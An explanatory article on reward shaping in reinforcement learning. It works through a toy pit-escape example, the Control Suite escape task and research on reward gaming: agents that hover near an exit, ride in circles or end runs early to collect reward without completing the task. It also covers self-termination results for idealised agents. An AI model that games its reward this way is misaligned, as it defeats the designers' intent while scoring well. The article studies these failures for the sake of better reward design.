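# Task rewards and shaping rewards: what a reward for distance from a trap or a goal teaches a learner

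## Task reward, shaping reward and proxy reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A reward is a number, and the task's designer decides what earns it. Often the result the designer wants happens too rarely for an untrained program to learn from, so designers also reward signs of progress. For example, they might reward a robot arm for moving its gripper closer to a handle, or a simulated walker for moving forward. Adding such rewards is usually called reward shaping. It can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also lead a program to collect rewards for progress without ever completing the task.

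### A robot in a pit

A robot starts at the bottom of a pit. Its position is numbered from 0 at the bottom to 3 at the rim and 4 outside. At each time step it can climb one position, drop back one or stay (at the bottom it can only climb or stay). The robot's position is the *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The possible moves are the *actions*. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always climb" or "climb with probability 0.6, otherwise stay". Learning means changing the policy in response to rewards.

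Stepping out, from position 3 to 4, gives the robot a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Position 4 is a *terminal state*, so the run ends there and no further reward follows. The robot then goes back to the bottom for another try.

What the learner tries to make large is the *return*, which counts all the rewards of a run and not just the next one. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter that sets out this formalism, define it as

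G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth now. One of their exercises takes γ = 0.5 and a run of five rewards: −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. The 6 is easily the largest reward in the run, but two steps of delay cut it to 1.5. In the pit γ = 0.9, so each step of delay costs a reward a tenth of its remaining value.

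Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Discounting also makes the return depend on when rewards arrive. Sutton and Barto ask why a robot that gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, shows no improvement at escaping. Part of the answer is that the return is the same whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the rewards don't favour a faster escape. Designers often fix this by giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze, but a discount factor below 1 also works.

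### What each reward is for

The reward of 1 for leaving the pit is a *task reward*, which the designer uses to specify what the robot should achieve. In the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, Wiewiora (2017) calls this the natural reward of a problem, such as a win or a loss in a game, or profit in finance. A *shaping reward* is an additional reward whose only purpose is to guide learning, such as a small bonus for being higher up in the pit.

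Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the task reward as R and the shaping reward as F. The learner trains on R + F, but its designers judge it on R alone. Shaping can therefore go wrong, because a policy that scores well on R + F may score badly on R. The learner receives only the sum at each step, so a reward of 0.3 leads to the same policy adjustment whether it came from R, F or a mixture of the two.

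A *proxy reward* replaces the task reward because the real aim is too rare or too hard to measure. Suppose the robot has an altimeter but no sensor that can detect whether it has left the pit, and the designer rewards it for the altimeter reading. Height is then the robot's only reward, rather than a hint about how to earn another one. Bahrpeyma gives an example from language model training, where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The model then gives each new answer a single score, which stands in for what people would have thought of it. Bahrpeyma reserves the word "shaping" for additions to the task reward and treats replacing it as a separate mechanism. The distinction matters because the best-known mathematical guarantees in this area apply directly only to additions.

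The same learned reward can serve as a proxy reward or a shaping reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compares several ways of training simulated robot arms. One of them, RL-VLM-F, asks a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) which of two pictures better fits a description of the task, and learns a reward from the answers. Its inventors meant it for tasks that have no reward, where the learned reward serves as a proxy. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters added the arm's success reward to the learned one, which made the learned reward a shaping reward without changing how it was learned.

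Whether a reward is a shaping reward or a proxy matters most when training goes wrong. A designer who has only added a shaping reward F can ignore F after training and count how often the robot gets out of the pit. A designer who used a proxy may have no such count and can't tell from a high score alone whether the robot did well, so somebody has to check whether it is still in the pit.

### Why pay for anything except success?

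Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding intermediate steps. They argue that a chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earns reward for taking pieces, it may find ways to take pieces but still lose the game. The reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A designer who knows something useful about how to achieve the goal can build it into the learner's initial policy or its initial estimates of the expected return from each state.

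This advice is sound, but it is not always easy to tell a goal from a hint about how to reach it. The same chapter mentions researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding it at every step in proportion to its forward motion. Forward motion could be what they wanted, or it could be a hint about how to walk.

The larger difficulty is that a reward for success alone is usually a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only at rare events. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A learner that chooses at random will succeed about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about one in a million. Until it succeeds, every attempt scores 0, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer one attempt to another. (The pit is too small to have this problem, because a robot that moves at random will soon get out.) Even when the learner succeeds, the reward comes at the end of a long sequence,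 so it still has to work out which of its earlier actions helped.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how much the effect of a task reward can depend on the model's initial success rate. In one comparison, a video-generating model trained on puzzles received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. On mazes, its success rate rose steadily from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots with paths that must not cross, its success rate started at 2.4 per cent, stayed between 2.3 and 2.6, and finished at 2.5.

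The training method explains the difference. The model makes a group of attempts, and training compares them and strengthens whatever the better ones did. If every attempt in a group fails, the success-only reward provides no way to tell them apart. With groups of eight, for example, and puzzles of equal difficulty, about 82 groups in 100 would contain no success at FlowFree's success rate of 2.4 per cent. At the maze's 66.1 per cent, only about two groups in ten thousand would contain none. The success-only reward correctly defined a solution to FlowFree, but the model could learn very little from it because it hardly ever found one.

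A *dense reward*, given at most steps, avoids this problem. In the robot-arm comparison, the sparse reward is 1 for moving into a goal state and 0 for every other transition. For a simulated kitchen, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* defines the dense reward as the sum of two negative distances, from the gripper to the object's handle and from the object to its target position. With the gripper 30 centimetres from the handle and the object 20 centimetres from its target, the arm would receive −0.5 (in metres). If it moves the gripper 10 centimetres closer to the handle, it receives −0.4. Even an untrained arm's first random movements now get different rewards, which the algorithm can learn from. The experimenters warn that such rewards may teach a policy that is not the best one for the task.

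Designers routinely take that risk. *RDA* (2026) tests a system that uses language models to write reward functions. It treats training on success alone as the lower baseline and the benchmark developers' dense rewards as a strong one. In ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, those dense rewards typically combine rewards based on distance with a bonus for success. In HumanoidBench, which uses simulated humanoid robots, they include terms for tracking objects, keeping balance and being near the goal. A learner trained on the dense rewards in either benchmark therefore spends much of its training being rewarded for something other than completing the task.

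### Where the word comes from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. By Skinner's later account, they had a sparse-reward problem, because they waited a long time for a proper swipe to reward and none came. So they began to reward anything slightly like a swipe, perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls.

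Psychologists call shaping the reinforcement of successive approximations. According to *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001), the term "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in an article by Skinner on how to teach animals. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the article says, the trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once that happens often, the trainer picks a higher line and stops rewarding the old height. Skinner had apparently never tried this on a dog when he wrote the article. The next year, a sceptical magazine writer brought him a young Dalmatian, and within twenty minutes Skinner had the dog running up a wall.

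In *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, Fernandez (2020) rewarded Fauna, a ewe who avoided people, based on her distance from the trainer. Fernandez first rewarded her for moving towards the trainer, then for standing within 3 metres and then within 1.5, and switched back and forth between those two distances over some twenty sessions. Fauna typically came only as close as the current rule required. When Fernandez tried to skip ahead and have her eat from the hand, Fauna would come within 1.5 metres and then walk away. Raising the requirement one step at a time worked, and by the end Fauna let the trainer brush her in 29 of 30 trials.

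This is only one sheep, and her reward for most of the sessions at 3 and 1.5 metres was that the trainer went away, so she had her own reason to keep her distance. Still, it is a very direct demonstration of a learner doing only what earns the reward. If Fernandez had kept the 3-metre rule, there is little reason to think Fauna would have ended up being brushed.

Machine learning took the term "shaping" from animal training but left out part of the method. An animal trainer withdraws the early rewards as training goes on, so a dog no longer earns a reward for the height it reached last week. A shaping reward in its standard form is a fixed formula that applies throughout training, so a robot that earned a bonus for height when it could barely climb still earns it when it climbs perfectly. Some current methods do change the requirement. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon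 Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains language models to plan trips with software tools, and one of its reward designs is a "curriculum" that starts dense and gradually becomes sparse, until only success is rewarded. Bahrpeyma reviews many other methods that revise the extra reward during training, and points out that the classical guarantees assume this reward never changes.

With a fixed shaping reward, the finished policy is the one that does best on R + F, which may not be the one that does best on R. Bahrpeyma's standard example is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, collecting rewards for progress, instead of going to its destination. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures to extra rewards that are not derived from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

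*Reward gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring high on the reward as written while failing at what the designer wrote it for. The learner is doing what its training selects for, so reward gaming requires neither a malfunction nor an intent to cheat. Several researchers have proposed formal definitions of what counts as failing.

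## What an escape reward pays for

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated robot tasks that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. Its "escape" task is a larger version of the robot-in-the-pit example, in which a four-legged robot starts at the bottom of a bowl and has to climb out. The designers chose a *position reward*, which depends at every step on where the robot is and includes no term for getting out.

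### Inside the escape task

The program file that defines the task, dm_control's *Quadruped Domain* (2019), circulates in copies that other researchers have extended with tasks such as rolling and lying down. In one such copy, the robot's reward for each step is

reward = uprightness × distance

The distance factor is 0 at the centre of the terrain, rises linearly to 1 at the edge, and stays at 1 beyond it. The uprightness factor is 1 while the robot's torso is within 20 degrees of vertical, and falls to 0 when the robot is exactly upside down. A run lasts 20 seconds and each step takes 0.02 seconds, so a run has 1,000 steps and can earn at most 1,000 points.

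The shape of the bowl comes from another formula. If r is the distance from the centre as a fraction of the distance to the edge, then

height = 0.5 − cos(2πr)/2

The height rises from 0 at the centre to 1 at r = 0.5, halfway out, and falls back to 0 at the edge, so the "bowl" is a ring-shaped ridge. For every run, the program multiplies these heights by a new set of smooth random bumps, so some parts of the ridge are much lower than others.

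A robot standing upright on the ridge earns about 0.5 a step, or slightly more because the code measures distance in three dimensions and so includes the robot's height. If it gets there quickly and stays for the rest of the run, it collects nearly 500 of the 1,000 points without leaving the bowl. Crossing the ridge barely changes the reward, which is 0.49 a step just inside and 0.51 just outside. There is no bonus for getting out, and the run continues afterward.

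The best policy under this reward still leaves the bowl, because a step at the edge earns twice as much as a step on the ridge. But a robot that hasn't learned to leave can still collect a good part of the reward. It is unlikely to stop on the ridge, since the ground beyond slopes downhill. If it can't manage the climb, it will more probably stall on the inner slope, where it earns less than 0.5 a step but well above zero.

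### What the uprightness factor prevents

The code multiplies uprightness by distance, so a robot that stands at the bottom of the bowl earns almost nothing. If the code added the two instead, the robot could collect the full reward for uprightness without going anywhere. Multiplying also removes the reward for tumbling out of the bowl and coming to rest upside down.

It is a fairly weak deterrent to falling over, though. By the formula in the code, a robot lying on its side has an uprightness of about 0.52. Beyond the edge, a robot in that position earns about 0.52 a step, slightly more than it would earn by standing upright on the ridge.

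Multiplication also makes the start of the task harder to learn. The robot begins each run in a random orientation, sometimes on its back. At the centre the distance factor is close to 0, so the robot gets almost no reward for standing up until it also moves outward. It also gets almost none for moving outward while still on its back. The reward is therefore close to sparse for a robot that starts on its back, although it looks dense.

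### What a score of 237 means

Recent scores on the escape task are low. *DreamSAC* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for training agents that use camera images, learn to predict what will happen next, and practise within those predictions. The methods averaged 179, 208 and 237 points on escape, and the paper's own method, also called DreamSAC, scored highest. On a task of running across flat ground, the same three methods scored between 867 and 911.

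The running and escape scales start in different places, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that these robots can run but can't escape. The code for moving at a set speed gives an upright robot 0.5 a step for standing still, so a robot that never takes a stride can score about 500 at running. At the bottom of the bowl, the reward for standing still is close to 0.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more useful baseline. Eight methods trained on a dataset called Random-100k scored between 1 and 6 on escape, though they scored between 76 and 285 at standing up. An agent that scores 237 on escape has clearly learned to leave the centre of the bowl.

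A score of 237, or an average of 0.237 a step, is not enough to tell how far the robot got. An upright robot would score about that if it went a quarter of the way to the edge, roughly halfway to the ridge, and stayed there. It would score the same if it walked outward at a steady pace and was just short of the ridge when time ran out. The score could also be an average over runs in which a quarter got clear and scored 800 each, while the rest stalled and scored 50. Even a robot lying on its side on the ridge would score up to 260.

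An average well above 500 would show that at least some runs crossed the ridge, because a robot that never passes it can't earn much more than 500 in a run. An average below 500 doesn't show whether any did. The DreamSAC scores are averages over five training runs, reported without a measure of spread or a count of escapes, so they don't show how often the robot got out. They are also weak grounds for ranking the three methods on this task.

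### Position, progress, speed and arrival

A designer who wants a robot to get away from something can reward its position, its progress, its speed or its arrival. To compare these rewards, suppose one robot climbs straight out of the small pit in four steps. Another climbs one position, slips back to the bottom, and then climbs out, taking six steps in total. With γ = 0.9, their returns under each reward are as follows.

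| Reward | What a step earns | Straight climb | Climb with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The new position divided by 4 | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| Progress | 0.25 for moving up, −0.25 for dropping back | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Outward speed | 0.25 for moving up, 0 otherwise | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Arrival | 1 for stepping out, 0 otherwise | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, since a designer could multiply any of these rewards by 10 without changing which climb is better.

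A robot receives the position reward for time spent high up. This reward favours the quicker of these two climbs, but a robot that stays in the pit also keeps receiving it, which leads to some of the failures in the next section.

A *progress reward* is based on the change in distance since the last step, so a robot that stays still receives nothing. A robot that slips back loses the reward it had gained, apart from a small difference due to discounting.

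A reward for outward speed is the same as a progress reward if moving inward counts as negative speed. Here it doesn't, so the robot is rewarded twice for climbing the same stretch, and the slip raises its return from 0.86 to 0.95. The two rewards also differ if the speed reward has a target. If it stops growing at 3 metres per second, a robot that covers the same ground in faster bursts receives less reward.

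The arrival reward is the sparse task reward from the previous section, and it is the only one of the four rewards given specifically for leaving the pit.

Designers often combine several of these. MotrixLab's *Quadruped Robot*, the documentation for another simulation toolkit's version of the Control Suite robot, describes an escape task that keeps the uprightness × distance reward and adds rewards for outward speed and general locomotion. In the toolkit's walking and running tasks, the locomotion reward includes terms for torso height, heading and smooth actions, and penalties for bouncing, rolling and straying from the default posture.

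These additions should make the early stages easier. The robot also starts on its feet, facing a fixed direction, and earns some reward for its first outward step. But it can now collect part of its reward for moving well, even if it makes no outward progress. MotrixLab lists moving "primarily outward rather than spinning in place" as one expected result of training. There is still no separate reward for getting out, and falling over doesn't end the run. Although both tasks are called escape, a total reward from this version isn't comparable with a Control Suite score.

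### Escaping from a pursuer

The thing to escape from can also move. Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to chase targets that were themselves learning to get away. The escapees were simple dots that floated above the ground, so they had no need to learn to walk. Each escapee received a progress reward,

reward = d(t) − d(t−1)

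where d(t) is its distance from the chaser at step t. The experimenters used no discounting. During an uninterrupted chase, all the intermediate distances therefore cancel, and the total is the final distance minus the starting distance. An escapee that lets the chaser close from 3 metres to 1 and then gets back to 3 ends with a total of 0, exactly as if it had kept its distance throughout. A position reward would have paid it less for every moment spent close to the chaser.

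This allows risky manoeuvres. Some escapees ran at full speed or in circles, while others waited for the chaser and dodged at the last moment so that it ran past. Catching distance probably also contributed to this variety. The experimenters varied it between 0.5 and 1 metre across escapees, expecting short distances to encourage dodging and long ones to encourage wide circles.

Tang, Tan and Harada report that, in a contest between two learners, giving the escapee the negative of the chaser's reward did not work. The chaser earned a progress reward for closing the distance, scaled down when it was facing the wrong way, plus a bonus for each catch. It also lost points for awkward poses and lopsided movement. Negative rewards, combined with runs that could end early, would teach the escapee to run straight at the chaser.

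Suppose the escapee loses 0.01 points for each step it is chased. If it survives a full run of 2,000 steps, or four seconds, it loses 20 points. If it ends the run after 100 steps by colliding with the chaser, it loses only 1. The designer meant the negative reward to encourage escape, but it also encourages the escapee to end the run early.

The experimenters switched the escapee to the plain progress reward and made its training runs end only when time ran out. A fall by the chaser no longer ended the run, so an escapee that tripped the chaser could keep moving away and earn more reward.

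The paper doesn't report a test of either change by itself, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The new reward is the chaser's distance term with the sign reversed, without the adjustment for heading or the other terms. The distance term alone may therefore have been harmless, and the rule about when a run ends may account for much of the effect.

After three rounds of this training, the chaser caught 98 per cent of escapees it had not met before. Chasers trained on targets the experimenters had placed by hand caught 13 to 30 per cent. These figures show that the escapees were good training partners, but they are weak evidence of how well a progress reward teaches escaping, especially since the experimenters had set the escapees' top speed slightly below the chaser's.

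### How the reward changes the way a robot moves

An escape reward also affects how a robot travels. Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from a target and loses one point per second for every metre of remaining distance. It loses 12.5 points if it walks there at a steady 1 metre per second, and 6.25 at 2 metres per second. Every increase in speed saves points, so the best policy is to go as fast as the motors allow.

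Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, wanted to avoid this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They compare the behavior that a continuous distance penalty produces to "bang-bang" control, in which a machine accelerates at full power and then brakes at full power. On a real robot this is needlessly aggressive and can be dangerous. Penalties for speed and motor effort reduce the problem, but the designer then has to balance them against the distance penalty for each task. The distance penalty also discourages the robot from slowing down before a jump or walking around an obstacle.

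To fix this, they gave the robot its task reward only in the last second of each 6-second training run. At d metres from the target, this reward was 1/(1 + d²), so it was 1 at the target, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.2 at 2 metres. The robot also received the time remaining as an input. Arriving early earned no extra reward, so the robot could choose a route and a gait that kept the penalties for effort, collisions and hard footfalls low.

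The length of the reward period also affected behaviour. If it was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the run would end there, but a real robot would crash. When the period lasted a full second, the robot had to stop in a stable position.

Discounting also led the robot to wait until the last moment and then sprint, because the penalties for walking counted for less the later they came. To discourage this, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing almost still while more than half a metre from the target.

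The robot also needed help to start learning, because a reward that arrives only in the last second is sparse. Early in training, it earned a small reward for moving toward the target. The program removed this reward once the task reward reached half its maximum, much as an animal trainer stops rewarding the first rough attempts.

To test the remedy, they trained policies on six kinds of terrain with three rewards. The first was for matching a commanded walking speed, the second for being near the target at every step, and the third for being near it in the last second. The table shows the hardest version of each terrain that each policy crossed at least 95 per cent of the time in simulation.

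| Terrain | Commanded speed | Position at every step | Position in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (height of each step) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around (length) | 0.35 m | Never reached 95% | 0.85 m |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

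The pit was too deep to step out of, so the robot had to put its front feet on the rim and push itself up with its back knees. The robot trained to match a commanded speed could only get out of pits up to 10 centimetres deep, because its reward penalised the slowing down and changes of pace that climbing requires. Giving the reward in the last second raised the limit to 95 centimetres, compared with 65 when the reward was given at every step.

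This test didn't use the reward to measure success, so its results are much better evidence about getting out of a pit than an average score on the Control Suite task. A robot trained on position had to finish within half a metre of its target without crashing. The test was easier for the robot trained on speed, which passed if it covered 4 metres, even if it crashed afterwards.

The comparison between the two position rewards is less even. The experimenters developed their method using the reward given in the last second and ran the every-step version without further tuning, so some of the gap may reflect that extra development work. Training was less reliable with the last-second reward, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail.

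The evidence that rewarding a policy at every step produces violent movement rests partly on judgement. Rudin and colleagues never ran that policy on the real robot, because they thought its aggressive motions might damage the hardware. Their simulations didn't show that hurrying takes more energy. The two position policies had similar estimated energy use per metre, and the one rewarded at every step used less at high speeds. On the real ANYmal, the policy rewarded in the last second jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed onto a 0.55-metre box, though the climb required a motion-capture system to track the robot.

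If the Control Suite's escape task also rewarded position only in the last second, it would no longer reward hurrying. It still wouldn't reward escape itself, because a robot standing on the ridge during that second would receive half as much as one that had reached the edge.

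## Collecting the reward without finishing the task

A robot on the ridge of the Control Suite's bowl earns half the maximum reward at each step and would earn more by leaving. In the small pit, the same kind of reward can make leaving the worse choice, depending largely on what happens after the robot gets out.

### Hovering near the exit

Suppose the designer keeps the task reward of 1 for stepping out and adds a position reward. Each step earns x/4, where x is the robot's new position, so a step that ends at the rim (position 3) earns 0.75. If the robot stays at the rim forever, its return from there is

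0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5

If it steps out, it earns 1 for reaching position 4 and 1 for completing the task, and then the run ends. This total of 2 is less than it would earn by staying, so the best policy is to climb to the rim and stay there. The designer could make leaving worthwhile by raising the task reward above 6.5. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 75, and the task reward would have to exceed 74.

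Now suppose the run continues after the robot gets out, and every step outside earns a position reward of 1. Leaving is then worth 1 for the task plus 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for position, or 11 in total. The reward formula is the same as before, but the best policy is now to leave at once. The Control Suite's escape task avoids the problem this way.

Sending the robot back to the bottom after each escape also works, as long as the later climbs count towards the same return. From the rim, a robot that steps out and then climbs the pit repeatedly gets a return of about 9.2, compared with 7.5 if it stays there.

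Researchers have observed hovering in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. In a method called GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert and not from the learner. One common formula for the learner's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and is larger for steps that look more like the expert's. The learner therefore keeps collecting reward as long as it stays close to what the expert did. Finishing the task ends the run and stops the reward, just as stepping out of the pit does.

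Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested this formula on a simulated Kuka robot arm. The tasks included reaching a particular block in as few frames as possible and pushing one block against another. People demonstrated the tasks by guiding the gripper in virtual reality. Even with 600 demonstrations, the arm completely failed to imitate them.

The remedy was to treat the time after the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward. If the expert's runs end in success, the discriminator learns that the expert reaches this state, and the learner earns a reward for reaching it too. This resembles the version of the pit example in which the robot keeps earning rewards outside the pit. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

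Kostrikov and colleagues report that the arm failed, but not what it did during its runs. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) gives more direct evidence, because the experimenters measured how long runs lasted. In every environment they tested, GAIL with positive rewards failed to learn the task, and every run lasted until the time limit.

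Positive rewards can prolong runs even when they carry no information about the task. In another experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every step, so every step earned the same positive reward. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on this reward alone, without demonstrations. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's actions. Hopper's own task includes a bonus for surviving each step, so rewarding it for staying in the run happened to help. The same constant reward would give the robot in the pit a reason never to leave.

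### Going round in circles

A robot that earns nothing by standing still may be able to earn by moving back and forth. Suppose the pit robot gets 0.25 for each step outward, nothing for a step back, and the usual task reward of 1. From position 2, it can leave in two steps, for a return of

0.25 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.375

Or it can rock between positions 2 and 3 forever, earning 0.25 on every other step:

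0.25/(1 − 0.9²) = 1.316

With γ = 0.9, leaving is worth slightly more than rocking. With γ = 0.95, leaving is worth 1.44 and rocking is worth 2.56. Rocking becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.905. A designer might raise γ from 0.9 to 0.95 to give a distant exit more weight, but the robot would then get more discounted reward by never using the exit.

A progress reward also subtracts 0.25 for each step back, which removes most of the gain from rocking back and forth. Rocking forever is then worth only about 0.13 at either discount factor. Potential-based shaping, a more exact version of this idea, removes the rest of the incentive.

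The best-known example of looping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

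If the goal is far away, riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and takes it about 60 metres farther away during the other. If only the first half affects the reward, each lap earns as much as riding 60 metres towards the goal, and the bicycle can repeat the lap indefinitely.

In a 2016 talk on the work of Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen reduced this problem to a short chain of states. Each move along the chain has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage the bicycle to go forward, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns -1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. Without discounting, the bicycle can always increase its total reward by making another round trip before it reaches the goal. Raising the goal reward to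 a million wouldn't help, because the bicycle could still collect the million after another round trip.

An imitation reward can create a loop even though nobody chose to reward forward moves. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert that goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the second, so a learner that copies both moves gets a return of 0.77 at γ = 0.99. If the learner goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing, its return rises to 1.06. The backward move earns close to nothing, because the expert never made it, but repeating the first move earns the 0.3 again.

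People who give rewards by hand can also create loops that earn reward without finishing the task, because they tend to give more praise than criticism. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at records from 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave mostly positive reward.

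Knox and Stone call the result the "positive circuits" problem. If a learner can return to where it started and collect a positive total on the way, then with γ = 1 it can collect an unlimited amount by repeating the circuit. A learner that reaches the goal ends the run, so it collects only a finite amount. Hovering in place for a positive reward is the shortest such circuit. Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, repeating a circuit that averages 0.5 a step is still worth about 50.

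Knox and Stone tested this with the car, which has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They built 19 models from the records of 19 trainers, each predicting how much reward one trainer would give. They then trained new learners on each model, using discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 learners ended up failing to reach the top within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners trained with γ = 1, and all five were driving in circuits.

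These learners did collect reward. For 16 of the 19 models, every discount factor that led to complete failure produced more predicted reward than any discount factor that led to a better result.

The experiment may overstate how badly human trainers would do. The original trainers had been watching a program that acted only on its immediate reward, and the new learners couldn't get new feedback. Someone watching the car repeat a circuit might have stopped rewarding it. Knox and Stone doubt this would always be enough, because a trainer would have to make sure no repeatable circuit had a positive total reward, which is an unnatural way to give feedback.

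Knox and Stone recommend heavy discounting for tasks that end at a goal. This can work when a person rewards individual moves, since the learner doesn't have to look far ahead. It is much less useful when rewards are sparse. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step is worth only about 0.002. Knox and Stone also found that turning simple tasks into continuing ones, so that the learner can still collect reward after reaching the goal, reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. The pit calculation in which the robot returns to the bottom after each escape gives the same result.

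### Ending the run early

Designers often use a penalty for the distance that remains, like the one for the kitchen robot arm in the first section. In the pit, the penalty version of the position reward is −(4 − x)/4 for each step. A robot that stays at the bottom loses 1 at every step, for a return of −10. One that climbs straight out has a return of

−0.75 − 0.45 − 0.2025 + 0.729 = −0.67

where the last term is the task reward after discounting. Climbing out is much better than staying, so the penalty appears to work.

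Suppose the pit now has a drop at the bottom that ends the run without a penalty. Taking the drop gives a return of 0, which is better than −0.67. The robot's best policy is therefore to take the drop, even though it can climb out and would receive the task reward for doing so.

A task reward of 2 would raise the return for climbing out without a mistake to 0.06, just enough to make it the best policy. But if the robot wastes one step at the bottom first, its return is −0.95, so a robot that is still learning has good reason to prefer the drop. Once it takes the drop every time, it no longer practices climbing.

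The penalty is the position reward minus 1, since −(4 − x)/4 = x/4 − 1. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers the return of every policy by 10 and doesn't change which policy is best. When runs can end, it lowers the return more for policies with longer runs. The table shows returns when starting from the bottom, with a task reward of 1, the same γ and the drop available.

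| Policy | x/4 for each step | x/4 − 1 for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Climb out | 2.77 | −0.67 |
| Climb to the rim and stay | 6.78 | −3.23 |
| Stay at the bottom | 0 | −10 |
| Take the drop | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the positions in the same order, but the best policy is to hover under the first and to drop under the second, so neither leads to an escape. Subtracting about 0.7 instead of 1 would make climbing out the best policy. However, only values from about 0.61 to 0.80 work, and that range would change with the depth of the pit, the task reward or the discount factor.

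*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a related result for idealised agents that can learn about a very wide range of environments. Such an agent seeks its own death if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive, so whether it tries to preserve itself depends on the range of rewards the designer chose. The paper considers whether designers could use this as a safety measure, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, but notes that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

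*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* documents a case of a learner ending its runs early. It also reports results from training GAIL with rewards that were always negative. In the Empty and DoorKey environments, negative rewards worked best. There, the learner could end a run before time was up, and so stop the penalty, only by completing the task.

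In the GoToDoor environment, a run could end in more than one way. The learner trained with negative rewards had shorter runs than one trained with "neutral" rewards, but it succeeded less often. If it had failed by wandering until time ran out, its runs would have been longer. Shorter runs and more failures together are strong evidence that it was ending runs early without completing the task. The learner with neutral rewards took slightly longer because it was completing the task.

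Rewards that can be positive or negative may still have this effect early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues observed it with AIRL, another imitation method. A discriminator can easily tell an untrained learner from an expert, so the rewards are mostly negative at first. The learners commonly ended their runs early to avoid further penalties instead of trying to imitate the expert.

*DERAIL* (2020) provides two simple tests for such biases. In both, a learner can move between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the run. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the right policy is to keep going in the first and end the run in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending runs will do well on the second test and badly on the first, and one biased towards prolonging them will do the reverse. A biased algorithm could therefore look excellent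 if it were tested on only one of them.

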